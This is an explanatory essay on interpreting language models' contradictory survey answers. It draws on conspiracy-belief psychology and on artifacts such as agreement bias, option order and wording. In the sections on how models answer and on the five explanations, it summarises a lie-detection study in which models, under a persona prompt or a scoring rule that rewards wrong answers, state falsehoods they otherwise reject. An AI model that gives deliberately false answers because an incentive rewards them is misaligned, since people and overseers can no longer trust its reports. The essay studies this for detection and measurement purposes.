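# Reading an underlying stance from a language model's inconsistent answers

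## What does it mean to read one attitude from answers that cannot all be true?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from very large collections of text to predict how a text continues, and further training turns them into assistants that answer questions. Researchers now give these models questionnaires that psychologists and pollsters wrote for people, on politics, morals and trust in institutions, and use the answers to describe a model's opinions. The answers are often inconsistent, and sometimes a model agrees with two statements that cannot both be true. Anyone interpreting the results then has to decide whether the two answers show only confusion or come from one attitude that neither statement expresses on its own.

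Suppose a user asks a model whether it agrees that the 1969 Moon landing never happened (the hoax claim), and the model agrees. In a separate conversation, another user asks whether the astronauts of that landing found artificial structures on the Moon that NASA then hid (the structures claim), and the model agrees again. The two claims cannot both be true, because astronauts who never landed could not have found structures there. Both are false, but each fits the belief that NASA deceives the public.

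Both claims have adherents. The Space Review's *The truth, it is out there…*, an account of a press conference by the writer Richard Hoagland, describes two interpretations of NASA's loss of the high-quality videotape of the Apollo 11 moonwalk. Some conspiracy theorists think the loss conceals that nobody walked on the Moon. Hoagland replies that the astronauts did walk there, and that NASA is covering up what they saw, which he says was a set of glass structures several miles high. The two theories contradict each other, but both hold that NASA is hiding something. Psychologists have disputed whether one person ever believes both theories in such a pair since *Dead and Alive* (Wood, Douglas and Sutton, 2012) found that endorsements of incompatible conspiracy theories are positively correlated. *Just Dead, Not Alive* (van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues, 2023) attributes that correlation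 mostly to people who reject both.

### Stance and belief

To believe something, as philosophers use the word, is roughly to take it to be true (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Belief*, 2006). A belief is in a particular claim, and it is true or false depending on whether the claim is. A stance is a lasting attitude for or against something, such as NASA or a political party. It can show in many different claims without settling which of them the person believes. For example, someone can distrust NASA for decades without having a belief about whether the 1969 moon landing happened. It is disputed what a language model would need in order to have a belief or a stance, so for now "the model agrees" means only that its output expresses agreement.

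A little arithmetic shows how far the two can come apart. Suppose a respondent gives the hoax claim a probability of 0.45 and the structures claim 0.45 as well. There is nothing wrong with these numbers. They add up to 0.9 and leave 0.1 for everything else, including the official account. But each claim implies that NASA deceived the public, and the two cannot both hold, so

P(NASA deceived the public) ≥ P(hoax) + P(structures) = 0.9.

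This respondent is close to certain of the deception but thinks each story is slightly more likely false than true. The answers appear contradictory only if the questionnaire offers just "agree" and "disagree" and the respondent uses "agree" to mean "could well be". If "agree" means "more likely true than not", agreeing with both stories is a real mistake, because two stories that cannot both be true cannot each have a probability above one half. The same two answers may therefore reflect a mistake or a coherent suspicion, depending on what the respondent took "agree" to mean.

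Some evidence suggests that models, too, can lean towards a general suspicion and away from a concrete story. In *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*, Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2025) asked four medium-sized, openly available models to rate their agreement with 126 items from psychologists' conspiracy questionnaires, one at a time, from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral. Items claiming that the truth is hidden from the public averaged 3.8, while items about UFOs and aliens averaged 2.2. One model, which had its safeguards removed, agreed more than the others, but the other three still agreed moderately with the "hidden truth" items, much as human respondents do. Corso and colleagues speculate that training targets specific, explicit beliefs and leaves the vaguer mindset alone, and they do not take the scores to show a human-like mind. Whatever the cause, a high score on the general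 theme would have been a poor guide to these models' answers about aliens.

### Four things that go by the name of inconsistency

The Moon example is a case of logical incompatibility, which is a strict standard. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a benchmark of how models behave in their responses, counts two passages as a hard contradiction only if they are about the same object under the same conditions and at the same time, they cannot both be true, and the model has withdrawn neither. Loosely worded claims can easily fail this test. If the structures claim referred to "astronauts" in general, a model could accept both a sham landing in 1969 and a real one later without contradiction. van Prooijen and colleagues concede the same about one of their own pairs, since drug companies might withhold a cure for one cancer and obstruct research on another.

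The benchmark checks for contradictions within a single response. The Moon answers come from two conversations, so the model never had one answer in its context while giving the other and had no occasion to retract either. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), which translates models' moral answers into formal logic, describes a similar contradiction between responses to different prompts, where one makes equal distribution a strict duty and the other permits the opposite policy.

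Probabilities for two claims that exclude each other are incoherent if they add up to more than 1. Suppose a model gives the hoax claim 0.7 and the structures claim 0.6, and will buy a ticket on each claim for that many dollars, where a ticket pays $1 if its claim is true. A bookmaker sells it both tickets for $1.30. At most one can pay, so the bookmaker keeps at least 30 cents whatever happened in 1969. Economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and the size of the sure profit measures the incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, computed the largest sure profit available against models' forecasts of stock market events. They found substantial incoherence, which irrelevant details in the prompt could increase about tenfold.

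The amount of incoherence varies between systems, by about 4.5-fold across seven frontier models in *Latent Coherence* (2026). *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tests whether the probabilities a model gives to a claim and its negation add up to 1. Jev, a model that outputs probabilities directly, missed by 0.064, while two ways of getting probabilities out of an ordinary language model, Qwen3.8-27B, missed by 0.293 and 0.122. Even Jev overshot by 0.14 on sets of three exclusive options. Probabilities can be incoherent even where yes-or-no answers would show no contradiction. A model that gives 0.4 to each of three rival theories would presumably disagree with all three, but its probabilities sum to 1.2.

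When a model answers reworded questions differently, the inconsistency involves only one claim. For example, a model might deny that the landing was a hoax and then decline to affirm that the landing took place. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) give a subtler example, in which a model puts the probability of an event at 60 percent and then turns down a bet on it at two to one. The bet wins two points or loses one, so someone indifferent to risk should take it at any probability above a third. Smolin and Wilder ask whether this means that the model had no coherent belief. It doesn't have to, because the model may have one view and convert it badly into numbers or choices.

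A mix of left-wing and right-wing opinions is not a contradiction. A model's answers might favor both higher taxes on wealth and longer prison sentences, and one government could adopt both policies. The mix looks odd only to someone who expects opinions to follow party lines. It may bear on whether a single left-right scale describes the model well.

### How a model comes to give an answer

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process, so the same question can get different answers. A temperature setting controls how much the draw favours the likeliest tokens, and at temperature 0 the program always takes the top one. Even then, models that companies host for outside users do not give fully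 repeatable output, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, drawing those tokens the same way. Smolin and Wilder found that runs that shared a stretch of reasoning gave more similar probabilities than runs that shared only the question.

Nothing carries over between conversations unless someone arranges for it. A model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same, and beyond those it has only the text it is given. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the documentation for developers who build on Claude, describes the service as stateless by default, so the developer sends the entire conversation again with each new message. The developer can also write the earlier "replies" attributed to Claude. ChatGPT, however, can draw on past chats when its memory feature is on, according to OpenAI's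 *Memory in ChatGPT*, and a user who wants a clean start has to choose a temporary chat without personalization. An experimenter who forgets this may mistake the influence of an earlier chat for a fixed opinion.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe how training produces the character that speaks in a model's answers. They say that during pre-training, a model learns to continue all sorts of documents, and to do that well it has to model the people in them, including their goals and beliefs. To continue a story about an ambitious man whose former colleague wants a reference from him, for example, it must work out what such a man would do. Post-training then refines one character, the helpful Assistant, by reinforcing some of its replies and discouraging others. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to talk about this character's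 beliefs, as one does with a character in a novel, but find it more doubtful to talk about the beliefs of the model that produces it. They are unsure how complete their account is.

The model can still play other characters. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) shows the Moon landing question preceded by two different instructions. Told that it is a helpful assistant, the model cites overwhelming evidence that the landing was real. Told that it is "a staunch conspiracy theorist", it answers that the government obviously filmed the landing on a secret Hollywood set. The model's weights were the same for both replies. It is harder to tell from these data how readily models do this in general, because von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions on which all three of their models had played the part.

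### Five explanations of the Moon answers

If a model agrees with both claims, one explanation is that both answers express a negative stance toward NASA. This explanation predicts how the model will answer new claims. It should also agree that NASA falsified a Mars probe's findings, and disagree that NASA reports its discoveries honestly. The disagreement is stronger evidence, since a model that agrees with everything would also agree with the Mars claim. The pattern should also persist when the claims are reworded, and be weaker for accusations against, say, a shipping company. If the model agrees just as readily with accusations against the shipping company, the stance is a general suspicion rather than one specific to NASA.

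The answers could instead result from how the question is asked. Models may favour the word "agree", the first option, or whatever the question seems to presuppose. If so, the model will also agree, in the same format, that the landing went exactly as NASA reported, and it should stop endorsing two accounts when a single question lists all three and asks for one. Corso and colleagues included some oddball statements unrelated to conspiracies, and the ratings for these averaged close to neutral. That is evidence against a general tendency to agree in their four models, but it doesn't rule out every effect of format.

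The model may have no settled view. If asked about the hoax claim a hundred times in the same words, it might agree thirty times. If it agrees with the structures claim equally often, about nine pairs of answers in a hundred (0.3 × 0.3) will endorse both claims by chance alone, because answers in separate conversations are independent draws when memory is switched off. Two transcripts therefore prove very little, and researchers need to measure the rate of agreement over many runs and many related claims. If this explanation is right, the rates should shift with trivial changes of wording and should not depend on how hostile each claim is to NASA.

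Even consistent answers would not quite rule out a shifting internal state. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a guessing game in which the model must secretly pick an object and answer yes-or-no questions about it. The study distinguishes two failures. The model may contradict its earlier replies, or it may reply consistently while the object it favours internally changes between turns.

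Insincere or pressured speech would look different again. Here the model has the view that the landing happened but says otherwise, because the user plainly wants it to or because something in the conversation rewards the false answer. This effect is easy to produce on purpose. Von Klinski and colleagues showed models a series of questions with wrong answers, along with a scoring rule that rewarded wrong answers, and the models then became more likely to get the next question wrong than right. If this explains the Moon answers, agreement should drop when a neutral user asks and nothing rewards the false answer. The model should also keep using the truth in other tasks, for example by answering "twelve" when asked how many people have walked on the Moon.

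The remaining possibility is that several personas are answering. The model may be playing a character who thinks the landing was faked on film in one conversation and a character closer to Hoagland in the other. Each character is consistent, and the contradiction appears only when the researcher compares their answers. Researchers can test this by putting both claims into one conversation. A model playing the landing denier should reject the structures claim for that character's reasons, whereas a model that merely favours the word "agree" may well accept both claims. The persona should also hold related opinions, so a model that denies the landing should also dispute the photographs.

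These explanations can overlap, and some of the overlap depends on how lying is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie whenever it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, even if the character in play would stand by it. By that rule the staunch conspiracy theorist is lying about the Moon, though someone who grants the character its own beliefs would call the same sentence sincere. A persona can also have a stance. A character who distrusts NASA on principle might accept the hoax claim at one time and the structures claim at another, then give up one of them when shown both answers together, while still distrusting NASA.

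## When people accept contradictory claims, does a shared attitude explain it?

Psychologists looked for a lasting distrust behind people's contradictory claims before anyone gave questionnaires to language models. Wood and colleagues started from the familiar finding that people who believe one conspiracy theory tend to believe others, even about unrelated events. A common explanation was that the theories support one another, because believing that one plot succeeded makes others easier to believe. Two theories that contradict each other can't support one another in this way, so if people who favour one still favour the other, something else must connect them.

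In older research on prejudice, Theodor Adorno found that strongly antisemitic people complained both that Jews kept apart from society and that they were too eager to take part in it. He traced both complaints to the same underlying hostility. Following this reasoning, Wood and colleagues expected distrust of the authorities to explain belief in contradictory conspiracy theories.

### The Diana and bin Laden studies

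In the first study, 137 psychology students at a British university rated 17 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Three gave rival accounts of the death of Princess Diana, who died in a car crash in Paris in 1997. In one, a rogue cell of the British secret service killed her. In another, the killers were business enemies of Mohamed Al-Fayed, whose son Dodi died with her. In the third, she faked her death.

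A correlation runs from −1 to +1 and is positive when people who rate one statement higher also tend to rate the other higher. Ratings of the faked-death theory had a correlation of 0.25 with ratings of the business-enemies theory and 0.15 with ratings of the rogue-cell theory, though the 0.15 just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Ratings of the two murder theories had a correlation of 0.61. Students who rated the rogue-cell theory higher tended to give lower ratings to the statement that Diana's death was an accident (−0.75), so they were not simply agreeing with everything.

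The second study took place within six weeks of the May 2011 announcement that American forces had killed Osama bin Laden in a raid in Pakistan. This time 102 students rated the claim that he was still alive and the claim that he was already dead when the raid began. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.21. The students also rated a statement that the Obama administration was hiding something important or damaging about the raid.

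Wood and colleagues then ran a regression, which estimates how well one rating predicts another when a third is held constant. Belief in a cover-up predicted belief in both theories. With belief in a cover-up held constant, the "already dead" ratings no longer significantly predicted the "still alive" ratings. Wood and colleagues concluded that the two theories have no direct link, and that people endorse each because it fits a higher-order belief that officials deceive the public.

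The regression is weaker evidence than this suggests. If belief in a cover-up were the only link between the two theories, their correlation should be the product of their separate correlations with that belief, about 0.373 × 0.346 = 0.13. The observed correlation is 0.21, and a sample of a hundred is too small to distinguish the remaining 0.08 or so from zero.

Each theory also implies a cover-up, just as both Moon stories imply that NASA deceived the public. The ratings may be correlated partly because of this shared implication, whatever the students' general attitude to officials. The students also did not have to reject the official story to suspect a cover-up. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave an average of 5.00 to the statement that bin Laden died in the raid and 4.74 to the claim of a cover-up.

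### A correlation does not need believers

These figures don't show how many students accepted two incompatible theories. Hagen (2018), in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Belief Systems*, pointed out that the Diana correlations could arise even if no student believed the theories. The average rating of the faked death was 1.52 out of 7, so even a 2 was above average. Wood and colleagues had also compared the students who gave the faked death the lowest possible rating with everyone else. The first group averaged 2.75 on the rogue-cell theory and the second 3.47, but both averages are below the midpoint of 4, on the side of disagreement.

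A blogger later obtained the data. According to Climate Audit's *More False Claims from Lewandowsky* (2013), only two students agreed at all that Diana faked her death, both with a 5, and neither accepted any of the theories about who murdered her. The blog is partisan, and the post was an attack on Stephan Lewandowsky, a psychologist who had cited the finding. Still, the count is simple, and Wood did not dispute it in the reply the blog quotes. He answered that other ways of computing the correlation gave similar results, and that with so few believers in the faked death, few people should be expected to believe both that she faked it and that she was murdered. He thought the two murder theories, which blamed rogue agents and business rivals, made a better example. Two students accepted both of those, but as Hagen notes, the agents and rivals could have worked together.

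The bin Laden study has a different problem. It scored each claim by averaging people's agreement with it and their ratings of how plausible, convincing, coherent and worth considering it was. Wood and colleagues left out ratings of how interesting it was, because someone can find two rival theories equally interesting without contradiction. Hagen replies that the same is true of plausibility. He borrows an example from the philosopher Lee Basham, in which someone who has lost their keys suspects both the front door and the kitchen, and ticks "agree" for each, meaning "could well be".

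Some respondents do seem to answer this way. For *How (Ir)rational Is it to Believe in Contradictory Conspiracy Theories?*, Lukić, Žeželj and Stanković surveyed 252 people in Serbia and interviewed some who had endorsed incompatible theories. Some interviewees treated the theories as possible versions of events, while some held on to what they saw as the essential point and played down the details that clashed. The second approach is closer to a stance, because the person keeps the accusation and cares little about the story. Other people may accept both claims only to signal their distrust, which survey researchers call expressive responding. The study also found that beliefs in two theories were positively correlated only when the theories were unlikely to both be true, and that the correlation was absent or negative when they could not possibly both be true.

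### Separating those who trust the official story

van Prooijen and colleagues tested Hagen's suspicion on a much larger scale, although they do not present it as his. Their four preregistered studies, for which they had published their predictions in advance, covered 7,641 adults in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States and 28 sets of incompatible theories. Participants read the official account of an event, such as Hitler's suicide or the 9/11 attacks, and reported whether they believed it. They also rated two conspiracy theories about it from 1 to 5. In the fourth study the ratings came first, so that a verdict on the official story could not influence them.

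The correlation was positive for all 28 sets and averaged 0.40. It averaged 0.43 among people who believed the official story and −0.13 among those who disbelieved it, though the results for disbelievers varied widely. Two theories about climate change, that it is natural and that it isn't happening, correlated at 0.33 among Dutch disbelievers, but they correlated negatively in both American samples. In cases where one theory was that a person is dead and the other was that they are alive, the average was −0.25.

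To see how the sign can change, suppose 100 people answer yes or no to two incompatible theories, A and B. Sixty trust the official story and reject both, and the other 40 are divided.

| | Trust the official story | Distrust it | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject both | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Accept only A | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Accept only B | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Accept both | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

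For yes-or-no answers, the correlation compares the share who accept both with the share that chance would produce if the answers were unrelated:

r = [P(A and B) − P(A)P(B)] / √[P(A)(1 − P(A))P(B)(1 − P(B))]

Among all 100 people, 18 accept A and 18 accept B, so r = (0.06 − 0.18 × 0.18) / (0.18 × 0.82), or about +0.19. If the two answers were independent, about three people would accept both, but six do. Everyone who accepts either claim is among the 40 people who distrust the official story. Within that group, 45 percent accept each claim, so r = (0.15 − 0.45 × 0.45) / (0.45 × 0.55), or about −0.21. Independent answers would lead about eight of the 40 to accept both, more than the six who do. Within this group, then, people who accept A are less likely than the others to accept B.

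Adding more trusting people, who reject both theories, makes the overall correlation even more misleading. With 960 of them instead of 60, the correlation rises from 0.19 to about 0.32, while the share of people who accept both theories falls from 6 percent to 0.6 percent. With graded ratings, as in the Diana data, the correlation can be positive even when nobody accepts both. Finding out how common joint endorsement is requires counting the people who accept both theories.

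van Prooijen and colleagues did find joint endorsers, but few of them. In Association for Psychological Science's *Conspiracy Theorists May Not Always Think Rationally*, van Prooijen calls them exceptions to the rule. People who reject an official story often settle on one alternative. In one of the American samples, 509 of 796 people disbelieved that Jeffrey Epstein, the financier who died in jail while awaiting trial for sex trafficking, had killed himself. They gave an average of 4.39 out of 5 to the theory that someone murdered him, and 1.68 to the theory that he bought his way out of prison. Both theories accuse the authorities of deceit, so distrust alone can't explain why one was so much more popular.

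### Does the negative correlation refute a shared attitude?

Believing one theory doesn't generally make people more likely to believe its rival, but a shared attitude could still influence belief in both. If distrust raises belief in both theories, the two beliefs should correlate in a sample that includes trusting and distrustful people. Keeping only those who reject the official story removes much of that difference in distrust, so the correlation should shrink. It may well turn negative, because people in this group who accept one theory have reason to reject the other.

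Suppose 100 people assign probabilities to two contradictory theories, A and B. Sixty trusting people give each theory 0.01, 20 suspicious people give A 0.6 and B 0.3, and another 20 suspicious people give A 0.3 and B 0.6. The correlation between the probabilities for A and B is about +0.68 overall and −1 among the suspicious. No one's probabilities add up to more than 1, and no one thinks both theories are more likely true than false. General suspicion explains the overall correlation, but there is no joint endorsement for it to explain.

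*Still very much dead and alive* (Miani, Cruz and Lewandowsky, 2026), the main reply to van Prooijen and colleagues, argues that many conspiracy believers really are incoherent, though it agrees that correlations cannot show this. Lewandowsky is the psychologist whom the blog attacked. The three researchers converted the ratings of 8,590 people in eight earlier studies into probabilities, with the lowest rating as 0 and the highest as 1. They then checked whether the probabilities for two incompatible theories added up to more than 1, which would be incoherent. Among people high in conspiracism, a general inclination towards conspiracy theories, 58 percent exceeded this limit on at least one pair, against 11 percent of the others. Under their model, the chance of this was 91 percent for the strongest believers and 3 percent for the weakest.

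These percentages include people who do not endorse both theories. On a five-point scale, a 5 becomes 1 and a 2 becomes 0.25, so someone who strongly agrees with one theory and gives the other a 2 counts as incoherent, even though they have rejected the second theory in the ordinary sense. Miani and colleagues put joint endorsement in the van Prooijen studies at under 3 percent of participants on average. Believers can also exceed the limit by accident more easily, because giving one theory a high probability leaves less room for the other.

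The second study avoids most of these problems. It asked 469 Americans to rate the probability of explanations for invented events from 0 to 100, with both explanations on the screen at once. In one story, a politician's daughter vanishes from her ski school for three days. The conspiratorial explanations are that her father hid her to misuse public funds and that she was escaping from secret forced labour. The innocent ones are that she fell off a cliff and that she was caught in an avalanche. People higher in conspiracism were more likely to give a conspiratorial pair probabilities that added up to more than 100, and their totals exceeded 100 by more. Conspiracism made no reliable difference for innocent pairs.

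This is better evidence for a shared attitude than the original correlations, because a general tendency to give high numbers should have affected the innocent pairs as well. Both kinds of pair include explanations that could be true together. The father might have hidden his daughter in the place where she had to work, and an avalanche could sweep a child off a cliff. Loose wording alone would therefore not obviously explain the difference. Miani and colleagues also found that people high in conspiracism were more likely to give an explanation and its negation probabilities that did not add up to 1, even when the explanation was innocent. The researchers attribute this to weaker attention to logic, which would mean that a shared attitude explains only part of the incoherence.

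### Conspiracy mentality

The attitude behind such answers might be conspiracy mentality, which *Conspiracy Mentality Versus Belief in Conspiracy Theories* (2024) defines as a generalised political attitude that hidden forces conspire to manipulate world events. Psychologists usually measure it with the Conspiracy Mentality Questionnaire, which has five statements, none of which refers to a particular plot. One of them is that politicians usually do not reveal the true motives for their decisions.

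Its defenders, including the psychologist Roland Imhoff, argue that it does not depend on the details of particular theories. They also point out that its scores are less skewed than scores for specific theories, most of which most people reject outright. They further argue that a general outlook should be more stable than opinions about particular events, which may change with the news.

Conspiracy mentality, the general outlook, is stable over time, as one would expect of a stance. *Investigating the Stability of Conspiracy Mentality versus Specific Conspiracy Belief* (Bale, 2026) analysed 25 monthly surveys of 986 people in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. About 91 percent of the variation in conspiracy mentality came from lasting differences between people, and the rest from changes within the same person over time. But for 11 specific conspiracy beliefs the figure was 96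 percent, so these were, if anything, slightly more stable. Bale cautions that few people endorsed some of the specific theories, and someone who rejects a theory every month also counts as stable. Even so, the results don't support the idea that the outlook stays fixed while specific beliefs come and go.

Stability also doesn't show that the mentality explains anything. If it is just the tendency to accept conspiracy theories, citing it to explain why someone accepts them is circular. If it is a separate cause, researchers need to measure it separately and show how it works. *Conspiracy Mentality Versus Belief in Conspiracy Theories* favours the causal reading but adds that belief in particular theories may also increase general suspicion. The correlations between beliefs in unrelated theories may need re-examining as well, because van Prooijen and colleagues suspect that people who reject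 every theory inflate those correlations too.

I think the human evidence supports a modest version of the shared-attitude explanation. General distrust lasts, and it makes a person find conflicting accusations more believable, sometimes more than is logically consistent, but it seldom leads anyone to accept both.

### Conspiracy items given to language models

In 2025, Corso and colleagues gave language models items from questionnaires of this general kind, covering hidden truths, aliens and other themes. On some items, the models came close to human averages. People in an earlier survey gave 4.10 out of 5 to the statement that many very important things happen which the public never hears about, and the models gave 3.9. The models rated the statement that seemingly unconnected events are often the result of secret activities higher than people did, with an average of 3.8 compared with 2.88.

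Corso and colleagues also tried to induce the attitude by listing several conspiratorial statements in the prompt as beliefs, then testing the models on other items. Average agreement rose above 4.5 on all the conspiracy themes, including aliens, while agreement with unrelated control items hardly changed. The models had evidently learned which suspicions tend to go together. But the prompt supplied the suspicion, so the result can't show that the models already had such an attitude. The prompted models also agreed slightly more with statements in favour of open-minded thinking, whereas people who agree with such statements tend to think less conspiratorially.

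None of this shows joint endorsement of contradictory claims. A person can consistently agree that politicians hide their motives and that important events go unreported, and many people who accept the official account of the Moon landing would agree with both. Corso and colleagues chose most of their items because the items name no particular theory. A model could give every "hidden truth" item a 5 and still reject both the hoax claim and the structures claim. The paper reports no test of incompatible pairs, which would involve asking the same model about those two claims and the official account, then counting how often it accepts both claims.

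## How much of a model's inconsistency comes from the way it is asked?

A count of how often a model accepts both Moon claims would mean little if the model accepts most statements in that form. Some people agree with survey statements regardless of their content, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Language models have similar tendencies, and their answers can also change with the wording, the language or hints about who is asking. Any of these can make a model contradict itself even if it has no attitude to NASA.

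### Asking about each claim and its opposite

The usual remedy is to ask about each claim and its opposite, which exposes a model that agrees with everything. Asking whether the model *disagrees* with a claim then shows whether it tends to accept statements or just prefers the word "yes".

| What drives the answers | Do you agree that the landing was faked? | Do you agree that the landing was real? | Do you disagree that the landing was faked? |
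|---|---|---|---|
| The view that it was faked | Yes | No | No |
| The view that it was real | No | Yes | Yes |
| A habit of accepting any statement | Yes | Yes | No |
| A habit of rejecting any statement | No | No | Yes |
| A preference for the word "yes" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A preference for the word "no" | No | No | No |

Real answers are seldom this clean, because a model can have a view and a habit at once. With ratings, a little arithmetic separates them. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, assume that a habit pushes every rating the same way, while a view pushes the ratings of opposite statements apart. If F is the average rating of statements in one direction and R the average rating of their opposites, then on a scale from 1 to 5, with 3 as the midpoint,

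view = 3 + (F − R)/2

habit = (F + R)/2 − 3.

Suppose a model gives a 4 to both "the landing was faked" and "the landing was real". Its view is 3, which is neutral, and its habit of agreeing is +1. If it gives 5 and 3 instead, the habit is still +1 but the view is 4, so the model leans towards believing the landing was faked.

Meyer and colleagues applied this to answers from 56 models and almost 21,000 people on the same personality questionnaire. People who agreed more with statements like "I worry about things" agreed less with statements like "I keep my cool" (a correlation of −0.82). Models that agreed more with the first kind also agreed more with the second (+0.68). Across the questionnaire's five traits, habit accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the differences between models and 9 to 16 percent of those between people. Five models gave every item the same number. Closed models, including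 Claude Opus and GPT-5.4, had weaker habits on average than open ones, but still stronger than the average person's.

The percentages describe differences between models, not the share of any one model's answers that comes from habit. If developers train their models towards similar personalities, the models' views will hardly differ, and habit will account for most of the difference between models even if its effect is small. Similar personalities can't be the whole explanation, because the models' views also came out close to neutral, which firm shared personalities would not produce. The questions may be part of the cause, since some of them, such as whether the respondent likes going to parties, make little sense for a model. Trouble with the word "not" is a less likely cause, because the correlations barely changed when the researchers kept only reversed statements that contained no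 negation.

A habit, such as agreeing with most statements, can also make a model look more consistent than it is. On questionnaires where nearly all the statements pointed the same way, the models' answers to different items had an average correlation of 0.61, which psychologists would normally take as a sign of a real trait. On balanced questionnaires, the correlation fell to about zero. A conspiracy questionnaire made up only of accusations has the same weakness because suspicion and plain agreement both produce a high score. Including statements that deny the accusations would separate the two more directly than the oddball statements that Corso and colleagues used.

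### Do models prefer "yes" or "no"?

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for acquiescence with about 38,000 question variations across nine classification tasks in English, German and Polish. The neutral form of a question offered two options, such as "valid" or "void" for a contract clause. Other forms asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether it disagreed.

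In English, switching from the neutral form to a plain yes/no question raised the number of answers that the clause was void (now expressed as "no") by 31 to 203 percent. Four of the five models also said "no" to the "disagree" form more often than they had said "void" to the neutral form, although "no" now meant that the clause was valid. Braun concluded that models lean towards the word "no" whether it signals agreement or disagreement. There was no clear pattern in German and Polish.

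The evidence from the "disagree" form does not support this conclusion, because it uses the wrong baseline. Answering "no" in that form means choosing the *first* option. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option 2,915 times out of 3,394 in the neutral form, so if it answered on content alone, it would have said "no" about 2,915 times when asked whether it disagreed. It said "no" 1,390 times, and the other four models also said "no" less often than their neutral answers implied.

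Comparing the two opposite forms avoids the need for the neutral baseline. If a model has no preference for either word, its shares of "yes" answers to "do you agree" and "do you disagree" should add up to 100 percent. In Braun's English counts, they add up to 126, 120, 128 and 130 percent for the four open models and 98 percent for GPT-4o, so on this measure the four open models lean towards "yes". The neutral form is a doubtful baseline because it always listed the same option first. A preference for the first option would make "no" look more common in the other forms by comparison.

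Braun's data show that small changes of form can alter a large share of a model's answers. It is less certain how far this applies to opinions about NASA or to current models, because Braun used only legal texts and one wording for each form, and the newest model tested dates from January 2025.

In more recent tests, the preference differed from model to model. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked models whether it was wise to use a particular tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. Most of the models said "yes" too rarely. They then asked 16 of the models reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake. A preference for "no" makes a model look too cautious on the first kind of question and too rash on the second, so averaging the results cancels it out. In four models the apparent caution was almost entirely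 a preference for "no", but the other twelve were still cautious after averaging.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also finds extreme preferences for one answer word in current models, including models that reason before answering. It cites earlier work in which researchers measured such a preference on an input with no content and then corrected for it.

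A long run of "no" answers can also come from a real attitude. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put 48 Swiss referendum questions to models, and Grok voted yes on three and Mistral on eight. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, which the paper interprets as aversion to change. That would be a kind of stance, but a preference for the word "no" would produce the same votes, because a referendum asks whether to change the law. Asking whether to *keep* the present law would distinguish the two explanations, since a model averse to change should then say yes.

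Models can lean toward supporting a proposition when they write about it at length. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), six models drafted texts on 107 neutrally worded propositions that pointed in various political directions, and no model wrote mostly against any of them. The paper cautions that the choice and wording of the propositions may have contributed to this result.

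### The order of the options

Early models were very sensitive to how a question listed its answers. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 25 questions from an American census survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. All of them had a substantial bias connected with the label "A". When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, the answers tended towards an even spread, as if the models were choosing at random.

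The base version of Mistral Nemo, which has had no post-training, is an extreme case. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked it whether it supported or opposed the policies in an American election survey. It chose whichever option came first on every item. Anyone who had tested it only with "Support" first would have concluded that it backs every policy on the list, even ones that fit together badly. For three other base models, the most common answer was the same in both orders more than 85 percent of the time, so Aldahoul and colleagues dropped only Mistral Nemo from that comparison.

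The order of the options affects strong models' answers much less when a question has a right answer. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the American law school admission test, shuffling the options changed between 0.5 and 6.2 percent of frontier models' answers. It changed 25 to 30 percent of small models' answers but had no systematic effect on their accuracy, which suggests that the small models were guessing more than showing a preference for a position.

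Opinion questions have no right answer to keep a model's responses consistent. In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) gave open models questions from a European values survey in 5,760 versions each, covering every order of the five options, eight languages and small changes of formatting. The most consistent model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave its most common answer 59 percent of the time on average, compared with 20 percent for random choice. Its consistency varied widely between questions. When the researchers sorted the answers into agree, neutral and disagree, nearly all of its answers on taxes for the environment fell into one group, while its answers on whether work should come before leisure were spread almost evenly over the three.

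Averaging over the order of the answer options removes order bias but can leave a misleading score. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ran the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places respondents on an economic and a social axis, in 300 set-ups per model. They point out that a model that always picks the first option, or picks at random, lands exactly at the centre after averaging, so it looks moderate even though its answers have nothing to do with the questions. A model that always agrees can land well away from the centre, because agreeing with the questionnaire's statements shifts the score.

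### Wording, language and the person asking

Wording can change an answer even when the options stay the same. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), all nine models changed their stance at least once when the researchers paraphrased a question, and Mistral reversed its stance in 11 cases. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) changed only politically loaded terms, such as "illegal immigrants" in one version and "undocumented migrants" in the other. Open models switched sides in 16.9 percent of such pairs, and closed models in 4.2 percent.

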